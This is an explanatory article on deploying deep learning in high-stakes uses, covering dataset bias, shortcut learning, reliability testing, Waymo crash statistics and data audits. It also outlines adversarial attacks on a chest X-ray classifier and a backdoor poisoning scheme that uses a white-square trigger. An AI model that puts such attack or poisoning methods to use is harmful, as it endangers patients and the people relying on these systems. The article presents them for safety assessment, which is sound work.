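# When deep learning can be deployed in high-stakes settings, given dataset bias and adversarial spoofing

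## Why a network that tests well can still fail in use

Deep learning is a method of programming by example. It produces a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions or billions of them. Hospitals use neural networks to read scans, and carmakers use them to detect pedestrians and road signs. Some of these networks match specialists in tests but do badly in use, either because the examples misrepresented the world or because somebody tampered with the network's input. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a network where a mistake could result in the loss of a life, a person's liberty or a great deal of money has to deal with both problems. Good performance on untampered inputs is poor evidence of how a network will perform on tampered ones.

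### Behaviour without a specification

Engineers write ordinary safety software from a specification, a document stating what the program must do in each situation, and colleagues can check the code against it. Nobody can write a specification for reading a chest X-ray, because nobody can describe pneumonia in terms of pixels. Developers instead collect many thousands of X-rays, each labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A training algorithm runs an image through the network, uses a "loss function" to measure how far the output is from the label, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many passes through the X-rays, the outputs mostly agree with the labels. The resulting parameters are in effect the program, and nobody can simply read a rule off them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from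 a US scientific advisory body, calls such technologies "not specification driven" and notes that the established ways of validating safety software mostly do not fit them.

What developers have in place of a specification is a test. They hold back a random part of the collection, keep it out of training, and count the network's mistakes on it. If $P$ is the distribution that the labelled cases came from, $f$ the network and $\ell$ the loss, the test estimates

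$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

the average loss on new cases from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good result as a "contract" about aggregate performance on future data from $P$. The contract is narrow. An average can hide a group of patients for whom the network fails badly, and if the cases in use come from some other distribution $Q$, the test supplies no estimate of $R_Q(f)$ at all.

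Many different networks can also do equally well on the same test. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and no way to choose among them. They took production-grade training set-ups for photographs, medical images, language and health records, and retrained the networks while changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the starting parameters). Ordinary test scores barely moved, but the networks' results diverged on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. Flaws in the data cannot fully explain these failures, because copies trained on the same data failed in different ways. Approval of a trained network therefore does not carry over to a retrained copy with the same score.

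### What the scores measure

At a given alarm threshold, a network that makes a yes-or-no diagnosis has a sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, and a specificity, the share of non-cases it clears. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* evaluated a commercial detector on 948 emergency patients with breathlessness and found a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 66.0%. Four out of five alarms were right. That share depends heavily on how common the condition is among the patients tested, and the published numbers imply that nearly six in ten of these patients had the signs the detector looks for. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a clinic where one patient in a hundred has pneumonia, the detector would flag about 95 people with the disease and about 3,370 without it among 10,000 patients, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would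 be right.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The commercial detector's AUC was 0.923. An AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a hospital will get at the threshold it chooses, and it can be high for the wrong reason.

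### A classifier that learned the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-back images from those two institutions, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

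In the training data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. The images also looked different, partly because the small metal tokens that radiology technicians place on patients to mark left or right varied by site. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. Most individual regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital, even without the token.

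In this dataset, the hospital an image came from is a strong predictor of pneumonia. About nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the others from NIH, so ranking Mount Sinai images above NIH images usually places a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia. Zech and colleagues tested a trivial model that ranked images by hospital alone. Its AUC was 0.861, higher than the real network's AUC in Indiana.

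| Where the two-hospital network was tested | AUC | Specificity when catching at least 95% of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | 70.6% |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 | 45.1% |
| NIH alone | 0.733 | 23.4% |
| Indiana | 0.815 | 23.0% |

The network's AUC was no higher within either of its own hospitals than in Indiana (middle rows), though at Mount Sinai it correctly cleared a larger share of the images without pneumonia. Within one hospital, every patient shares the same site, so the network cannot use the site to tell patients apart. This suggests that the network was not a good classifier that got worse in a new place. Its AUC of 0.931 applied only to the two hospitals' patients combined, a mixture that no hospital treats.

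The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 images there had the pneumonia label. Zech and colleagues got better evidence for the mechanism by building training sets with the same overall share of pneumonia but different splits of the cases between the hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

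The hospital's mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the dataset but has no reliable link to it in the world. Shortcuts arise from dataset bias, a systematic difference between the data used to train or test a model and the cases it will handle in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to separate stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with that layout but did no better than chance once the shapes moved. It could have classified the training pictures equally well by shape, position or number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and no test with the same layout can reveal which rule it learned. Collecting more data does not fix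 this by itself. If nearly every photograph of a cow shows grass, a million more such photographs strengthen the link between cows and grass.

Even a model that starts out well matched to its patients may become less so through distribution shift, a difference between the cases it was trained on and the cases it receives later. This can happen within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 classifier for chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on images from its original collection, which ended in February 2021, but 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution, which ran to January 2022.

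These networks are narrow, and most are several years old. The large general-purpose models of 2026, which take in text and images together, are much more capable. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning (2026)* found that only the most recent of them did well in most of its tests of whether medical images line up. Smaller models tuned to one such task could match or beat them on it, but carried over less well to others. *ClinEdge (2026)* tested seven leading systems on 32 real patient cases, each containing something known to defeat pattern-matching. The systems tended to stop at the first abnormality in an image and to follow a misleading patient history over a scan that contradicted it. Their wrong answers were fluent and expressed no doubt. Thirty-two deliberately difficult cases cannot give a failure rate for ordinary patients, but they show that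 a confident answer from a current model does not mean it has read the image properly.

### When somebody picks the input

A classifier can also fail because someone wants it to. For example, an insurer might pay for an expensive follow-up scan only if the classifier finds disease, which would give a clinic that wants to sell more scans a reason to fool it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) describes scenarios like this and tests whether the attack would work. Its chest X-ray network, which looked for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), was right on 94.9% of unaltered test images. For each image, the attack computed which way to change every pixel to push the network towards the wrong answer, made a tiny change in that direction, and repeated this 20 times, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The altered images looked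 the same to a human eye, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%, and its average confidence in its answers was 100%.

That attack needs a copy of the network. Finlayson and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't, in which they used a separate network they had trained themselves to create the altered images, then fed those images to the target. The target's accuracy was 15.1%, so keeping the model secret helped a little but not nearly enough.

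Such an image is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Spoofing means presenting a system with something false, either in the physical world or in its input data, such as a mask, a doctored road sign or a fake sensor signal. A clinic that submitted a sick patient's X-ray under a healthy patient's name would be spoofing, even if it left the image unaltered. Some attacks fit both terms. The National Academies cite a 2018 demonstration in which stickers on a stop sign made a car's vision system report a speed limit.

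Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a version called a backdoor, in which the planted examples tie a particular pattern to the attacker's preferred answer. Someone might add X-rays that carry a small white square and the label "healthy", and the model would then label any film with the square healthy. The square works like the hospital's mark, except that an attacker put it there and knows how to use it.

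### Natural error and chosen error

When no one deliberately chooses the inputs, a model's failure rate is the probability that an input falls in the set $E$ of inputs it gets wrong, $\mu(E) = \Pr[x \in E]$. A deployer can estimate this rate by drawing cases from the place of use and checking the model's answers, and the estimate becomes more precise as the sample grows. Dataset bias makes this harder, because the sample may come from the wrong place, but the remedy is a better sample. Shortcut failures happen at some natural rate, which sampling can measure.

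An attacker looks for errors instead of drawing inputs at random. If the attacker can move an input by up to a distance $\varepsilon$, the risk depends on $\Pr[d(x,E) \le \varepsilon]$, the share of cases with at least one error within that distance. This share can be close to 1 even when $\mu(E)$, the error rate on random draws, is close to 0.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrate this clearly in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained a network on an artificial task, deciding whether a point in 500-dimensional space lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 around the same centre. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. They then searched for mistakes, staying on the spheres so that every point was a legitimate one, and found them. The nearest error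 they could find was on average 0.18 away from a typical point on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved a limit that holds for any model on this task. In $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error can be at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))/\sqrt{n}$, where $\mu(E)$ is the error rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With $n = 500$, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to roughly 0.10. Cutting errors ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, raises the limit only to about 0.21, so even a very large improvement in average accuracy allows only a modest gain in protection.

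How far this applies to real images is an open question, and Gilmer and colleagues do not claim that vulnerability is inevitable. A simpler network whose form suited the problem learned the task perfectly from the same 50 million points. When they cut its training set to one million points, it still made no mistakes on 20 million random tests, yet errors existed. The X-ray experiment shows directly that a medical imaging network can test well and still be vulnerable, since accuracy was 94.9% on unaltered images and 0% on altered ones. An attacker who has found one failing input can also submit it repeatedly, so the failure rate in use depends partly on the attacker. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that no attack will succeed under stated conditions. NIST notes that no comparable security proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use, and that most defences are relied on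 because they have appeared to work so far.

### High stakes, and the work they call for

The National Academies define safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context. What makes a setting high-stakes is partly severity, but reversibility matters too. A second reader can correct a missed pneumonia the next morning, but an unnecessary operation cannot be undone. The number of people affected also matters, because one network installed in 200 hospitals repeats the same mistake in all of them. So does whether those people can object. In 2018 an autonomous Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the car's perception system had switched between the classifications "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed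 the braking. The pedestrian had no chance to contest the classification or decline to take part in the trial. A job applicant whom a network rejects may recover from the error, but the stakes are still high for that person if there is no explanation or appeal.

A deployer in a high-stakes setting first defines the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and sets the failure rate that the use can tolerate. The deployer next audits the training and test data for bias and shortcuts, then tests the system at new sites and on each subgroup of people or inputs whose results need separate reporting. The deployer then states a threat model (who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change) and has testers attack the system on that basis, using altered inputs, poisoned data and spoofed sensors or identities. Where the mathematics allows,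 a certificate can prove that no change to a given input within a stated limit will alter the output. Errors will remain, so the design has to allow for them, for instance through abstention, where the model passes a case to a person instead of answering, or through a runtime monitor, a separate component that can take over from the model or stop it. The deployer puts all this evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for the stated use, and must keep that case valid after release. At any stage the deployer may conclude that deep learning should not be used for this purpose at all, a possibility that the psychologist Gary Marcus raised in his 2018 critique of the method.

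## Setting the failure rate the use can bear and the testing needed to show it

Before testing starts, a deployer can work out which cases the network will handle, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and what would happen without the network. A failure rate means little without this information. It determines how much testing the system needs, and sometimes it shows that no feasible amount would be enough.

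### The conditions and the hazards

The deployer starts by writing down the operating domain. This might include the scanner models, patients' ages and minimum image quality for a screening network, and it covers road types, speeds, weather and time of day for a driverless car. Developers can choose a narrow domain. The National Academies point out that a car that drives itself only in daylight on dry freeways can still count as highly automated.

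The description should also state how often each kind of case will come up, because a failure rate belongs to a network and a mix of cases together. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the rate in a way that makes this explicit:

$$\text{failure probability per demand} = \sum_x \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y(x)]\; O(x)$$

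Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer, $y(x)$ is the right one, and the bracketed term is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. $O(x)$, the operational profile, is the probability that input $x$ comes up in use. Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 1% of ordinary images and on 10% of images from rainy nights. The same network then has an overall failure rate of 1.45% if rainy nights make up 5% of its images, and 3.7% if they make up 30%.

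Next, safety engineers try to list every way the system could hurt someone, estimate the severity and probability of each harm, and change the design until the combined risk is tolerable. Some hazards involve no malfunction. The National Academies cite ISO 21448, a vehicle standard that covers systems that work as designed but meet a situation beyond their abilities, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways. In a screening programme, the network might miss a tumour, or flag a healthy person who then has an unnecessary biopsy. A clerk might upload a scan under the wrong name, or radiologists might grow used to the network being right and stop looking hard at the scans it clears. Of these, an ordinary test set measures only the misses and the false alarms.

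Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, count an unwanted outcome as a harm only when its effect on people passes some threshold of severity, so a bad film recommendation is not a safety problem. They also distinguish risk from uncertainty. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and a deployer can calculate it. Uncertainty arises when nobody knows the probabilities, for instance because the training cases came from a different population, and calculating the average harm will not reveal it.

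### Pricing the errors

Take a programme that screens 100,000 people, of whom 5% are ill, using a network with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. The network misses 650 of the 5,000 ill people and raises 9,500 false alarms among the 95,000 healthy ones. To add these together, the deployer needs an exchange rate. Suppose a missed case does as much harm as 20 false alarms. In general, if $N$ is the number of people, $\pi$ the share who are ill, $s$ the sensitivity, $t$ the specificity and $c$ the price of a miss in false alarms, the expected cost is

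$$C = N\,[\,\pi(1-s)\,c + (1-\pi)(1-t)\,].$$

| Option | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 5,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| The network | 650 | 9,500 | 22,500 |
| A specialist at 95% on both measures | 250 | 4,750 | 9,750 |

The network removes more than three-quarters of the harm that would occur with no screening, but it does more than twice as much harm as the specialist. Whether it is good enough depends on what would happen if the deployer rejected it. A hospital with enough specialists to read every scan should let them do so. If a region's specialists can read only half of the scans and the rest go unread, the total harm without the network is 54,875, and using the network is much better. On these numbers, specialists would have to reach about 86% of the population to do better than the network alone.

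How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm is a value judgement, and Varshney and Alemzadeh note that it depends on whose perspective the calculation takes. A patient, an insurer and a surgeon may well disagree about how bad an unnecessary operation is. Before trying to settle the disagreement, it helps to check whether it would change the decision. Here the network beats no screening as long as a miss is worse than about 2.2 false alarms, and the specialist beats the network however the two errors are weighted, because the specialist is better on both measures.

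The share of people who are ill can matter more. If it were 0.5% instead of 5%, using the network would cost 11,250 and not screening would cost 10,000, so the same network would do more harm than good.

The deployer can also use the relative harm of misses and false alarms to set the alarm threshold. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, an alarm is worthwhile for anyone whose chance of being ill is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. This only works if the network's scores are reliable as probabilities, and many networks' scores are not.

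The calculation also gives a failure rate that the use can bear. At 90% specificity, false alarms add 9,500 to the network's total. To match the specialist's total of 9,750, the network could miss at most 12 of the 5,000 ill people, a miss rate of about 0.25%.

An expected cost, like a test score, is an average, so it can hide a group that the system serves badly. Societies also don't set their limits by calculating expected cost alone. Varshney and Alemzadeh contrast the hundreds of thousands of road deaths a year that the public tolerates with the tens of deaths in commercial aircraft. The National Academies say that setting a tolerable risk requires discussion among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and that the tolerable risk can differ for the same aircraft in commercial and military use. A limit that is too loose leads to deaths, but so can one that is too strict, if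 it blocks a technology that would have saved lives.

### One failure in a billion

Machine learning is far from meeting the strict limits set for the most dangerous systems. The National Academies report that a common target for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion, while the best image classifier they cite is wrong on 3.0% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Taken at face value, that error rate is 30 million times too high.

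The 97.0% that Tan and Le (2019) reported in *EfficientNet* is generous because it is a "top-5" score, which counts the network as right if any of its five guesses per picture is correct. With one guess, it was right 84.3% of the time. Later networks have passed 90% with one guess, but that does little to close a gap of this size.

The two numbers also have different units. The classifier's score counts errors per image. The National Academies give the safety target without a unit, but aviation engineers usually state it per flight hour, for failures that could bring down the aircraft. A car's camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a classifier with a 3% error rate would get 1,080 of them wrong. One bad frame among many good ones rarely changes what the car does, but errors often come in runs, as they did before the Uber crash in Tempe. No fixed factor converts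 image errors into crashes, so testers have to measure failures of the whole vehicle.

The target also applies to the whole vehicle rather than to each component. A component that errs on several images in a hundred can be part of a system that meets the target if other parts catch its errors. For example, a radar still works when the camera is dazzled. The National Academies conclude that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap by themselves and that system designers must close it.

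Most uses do not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Safety engineers grade systems by "safety integrity level", from 1 to 4. According to the National Academies, traffic lights at a junction could be level 1, while the electronic flight controls of an airliner would need level 4. Aviation shows that very low rates are possible, at least when engineers have specifications to work from. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

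### How much clean testing a claim needs

Suppose a system fails in any given hour with probability $p$, independently of the other hours. The chance that it gets through $n$ hours without failing is $(1-p)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. A tester who has seen $n$ clean hours can reject the claim that the failure rate is as high as $p$ if a clean run would have been very unlikely at that rate. "Very unlikely" means a probability of at most $\alpha$, and the tester's confidence is then $1-\alpha$. Setting $e^{-pn} = \alpha$ and solving for $n$ gives

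$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about $3/p$ trials without a failure. The trials can be hours, miles or patients, as long as $p$ uses the same unit.

To show that the screening network's miss rate is below 0.25%, testers would need about 1,200 ill patients, and the network would have to catch every one. With 5% of people ill, that means screening about 24,000 people and using another method to determine which of them are ill. Hospitals can run a trial this large.

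To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, testers would need about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With ten thousand copies of the system running continuously, this would take about 34 years. A single failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Even these figures assume that the test cases come up as often as they will in use, that the system does not change during the test, and that the testers notice every failure. The formula also does not cover inputs chosen to make the system fail. By this formula, the 20 million error-free tests in the sphere experiment by Gilmer and colleagues put the network's error rate below about one in 6.7 million, but a deliberate search still found errors.

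### Can anything else stand in for the hours?

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing cannot establish failure rates this low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined ways to reduce the testing required and found that none worked. One was to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but this still takes enormous amounts of testing to support a claim about very rare failures. Another was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by vote. The gain depends on the versions failing independently, and experiments had already shown that separately written programs sometimes fail on the same inputs. Confirming independence at the level required would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate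 directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead a reasonable person to believe. Suppose an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate $\lambda$ and treats all values as equally plausible. After $t$ clean hours, the assessor's belief about $\lambda$ has the density $te^{-\lambda t}$, and the probability of another $t$ clean hours is

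$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{2}.$$

If a system has run for a year without failing, that record alone supports only an even chance of another year without failure. A few thousand hours of testing cannot support a claim about a billion hours unless the tester also has a strong belief, from some other source, that the system is reliable.

Engineers usually have evidence besides operating hours. They have reviewed the design, analysed its parts and perhaps proved some of its properties. Suppose this earlier work justifies 90% confidence that a system fails only once in a billion hours, and that if the engineers are wrong, it fails once in a million. Testing alone would need 3 billion failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence. Starting from 90%, it takes about 750,000, which a hundred machines could complete in under a year.

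So little testing is enough almost entirely because of the starting belief. If the alternative to one failure in a billion hours is two in a billion, the same step from 90% to 95% takes about 750 million hours, because failure-free running hardly distinguishes the two rates. The assumption about how often the system would fail if the engineers were wrong therefore matters as much as the 90%, and it is harder to defend.

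A strong starting belief is especially hard to justify for neural networks. Assessors of ordinary safety software sometimes argue that a program may be free of faults, which is called "possible perfection". Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this can apply to machine learning, because networks have no specification that would define perfection and their failures are too easy to find.

System structure can also shorten the testing. If a system fails only when two independent channels fail in the same hour, each channel can fail as often as about once in 32,000 hours, which takes about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure to show. Butler and Finelli's objection applies fully here. If fog disables both channels in one hour out of a million, the system fails a thousand times more often than the target allows, and 95,000 hours of testing on each channel would probably never reveal it. Structural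 evidence is worth having when engineers can give a physical reason why the channels would not fail together, as with sensors that work on different principles, but it is worth much less when the channels are two networks trained on the same data.

### Deaths and injuries on the road

The formula has been applied to more data in driving than in any other use. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

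That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. Safer cars would need even more miles for the same precision, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human benchmark.

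*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists other estimates of the miles needed to show an improvement on human drivers' death rate: 5 billion from RAND for a 20% improvement, 5 billion from Volvo for 50% and 30 billion from Mobileye for 99.9%. It objects that all three relied on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes directly from the probability of seeing no deaths. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor argues that RAND's calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage, when no company would build one without taking many precautions first. On this view, the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

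In 2016 all of this was hypothetical, since Google's test fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. That project became Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes in which... | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
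|---|---|---|---|
| anyone had a reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| an airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| anyone died or had a serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

For injuries, this is strong evidence. The rates imply about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, and chance cannot explain a gap that large. The doubtful part is the benchmark, but if it is right, the true reduction is very likely between 79% and 85%. The reduction varies by type of crash, from 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections to 48% for front-to-rear collisions.

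### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Waymo started from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, which excluded freeways. It then gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. The resulting benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would have been wrong for both.

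Crash rates also have to be compared in the same unit. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and in 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad relative to human drivers as it is.

Many people never report a crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report all injury crashes to the federal regulator. Waymo therefore raises the injury figure for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, go unreported. This correction favors Waymo, but the reduction would still be roughly 74% without it, and the airbag comparison, which has no such correction, also shows an 82% reduction.

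The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, addressed the reporting problem by lowering the robotaxi crash count instead of raising the human one. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers reviewed 736 crash reports from several robotaxi companies and kept the 22% that they thought an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the rates at 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

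The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The IIHS results varied more across cities, with a 35% reduction in all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS data run only to 2024 and cover some of the same driving that Waymo counted, so the study is more a check on the method than independent evidence.

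Neither comparison adjusts for everything. Waymo's does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five cities it covers gets much snow.

The comparison group is also a choice here. The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and a passenger deciding between a robotaxi and a sober friend is making a different comparison. Waymo says that nobody has good mileage data for unimpaired, attentive drivers. The closest substitute it offers is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models with modern safety features. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. Reimer accepts human drivers as a starting point but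 thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million but don't pass RAND's test, because RAND's figure applies to miles without a death. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Its most severe category combines deaths and serious injuries, and the published figures imply only about three Waymo crashes in that category, against about 58 for human drivers.

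If none of the three involved a death, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, practically the same as RAND's human benchmark of 1.09. A record with no deaths would therefore show only that Waymo's cars are probably no more deadly than human drivers, not that they are less deadly. The comparison is also rough, because RAND's national rate includes freeways and motorcyclists and counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes.

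The large fall in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, because much of what prevents a serious injury also prevents a death. Waymo has simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such prior evidence can reduce the mileage needed. But these simulations only test whether the system avoids human mistakes, so they don't show what new mistakes it might make.

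### When the system changes under the count

The formula assumes that the system doesn't change, but Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Reimer points out in Sataua's report that today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Both points are fair, but a retrained network can behave differently from its predecessor even if it gets the same test scores, so the older miles are only indirect evidence about the current cars.

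Software updates limit the evidence on deaths much more than the evidence on injuries. Suppose only the most recent 40 million miles came from software close enough to today's to count. At the published rates, Waymo would have had about 27 injury crashes over that distance and human drivers about 151, still a clear difference. But 40 million miles without a death would only rule out death rates above 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human benchmark. A company that updates its software every few months could operate for decades without any single version driving enough miles to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. The evidence on deaths therefore has to come from the record pooled across versions, plus an argument that each update left the system at least as safe as before.

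A crash count is also less useful when the cars move to new kinds of road. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, but its comparison excludes freeways because it has too few miles there. Freeway crashes happen at higher speeds and in different ways, so an 82% reduction on city streets is weak evidence about freeways, and Waymo has to build up the count there almost from zero. A crash count can also miss a hazard. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, one reason was that several had driven into a closed construction zone. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

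## Auditing the training and test data

The testing formulas are valid only if the test cases resemble the cases in use and are labeled correctly. If either condition fails, a larger test only makes a wrong estimate more precise. A deployer can check both conditions by auditing the data, and much of the audit can be done before anyone trains the network.

### How bias enters a dataset

Bias can start with the choice of cases. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) compared the photograph collections then used to train object recognisers. The most distinctive cars in one collection appeared mainly in side view, while those in another were racing cars. Medical collections have a similar problem, since they contain only people who came to a particular clinic and had the scan.

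How people record the cases matters too. Photographers tend to frame objects in similar ways, and hospitals differ in their scanners, settings and X-ray markers.

The cases without the condition need as much scrutiny as those with it. Torralba and Efros trained car and person detectors on single image collections, then tested them with "no car" and "no person" examples drawn from six collections instead of one. For three popular collections, performance fell by about 20%, apparently because the detectors mistook some of the unfamiliar examples for cars or people. Similarly, a pneumonia detector whose "no pneumonia" training examples were all healthy lungs may mistake fluid from heart failure for pneumonia.

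Labels can also introduce errors. Categories are often vague, and two people may label the same thing differently. Even an accurate label can measure the wrong thing.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick out patients who needed extra help. Its risk score predicted each patient's health care costs as a proxy for illness. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients because their access to care is unequal, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting this would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

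More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed the problem. Suppose a health system spends $1,000 per unit of illness on one group and $800 on another. Even if the predictions are exactly right, a patient with a predicted cost of $8,000 has 8 units of illness in the first group and 10 in the second. An ordinary test would not reveal this gap, because the test labels are also costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in patients' records. An auditor can do the same for any proxy, such as arrests as a stand-in for crime, but needs a better measure of what the deployer cares about for at least a sample of cases.

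### "Name That Dataset"

Differences in how people chose and recorded the cases are harder to spot than a proxy label, which anyone can find by reading the documentation. Torralba and Efros looked for these differences with a game they called "Name That Dataset". If several image collections were all fair samples of the same world, nobody should be able to tell which one a picture came from. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 collections, then tested it on new images. It identified the correct collection 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

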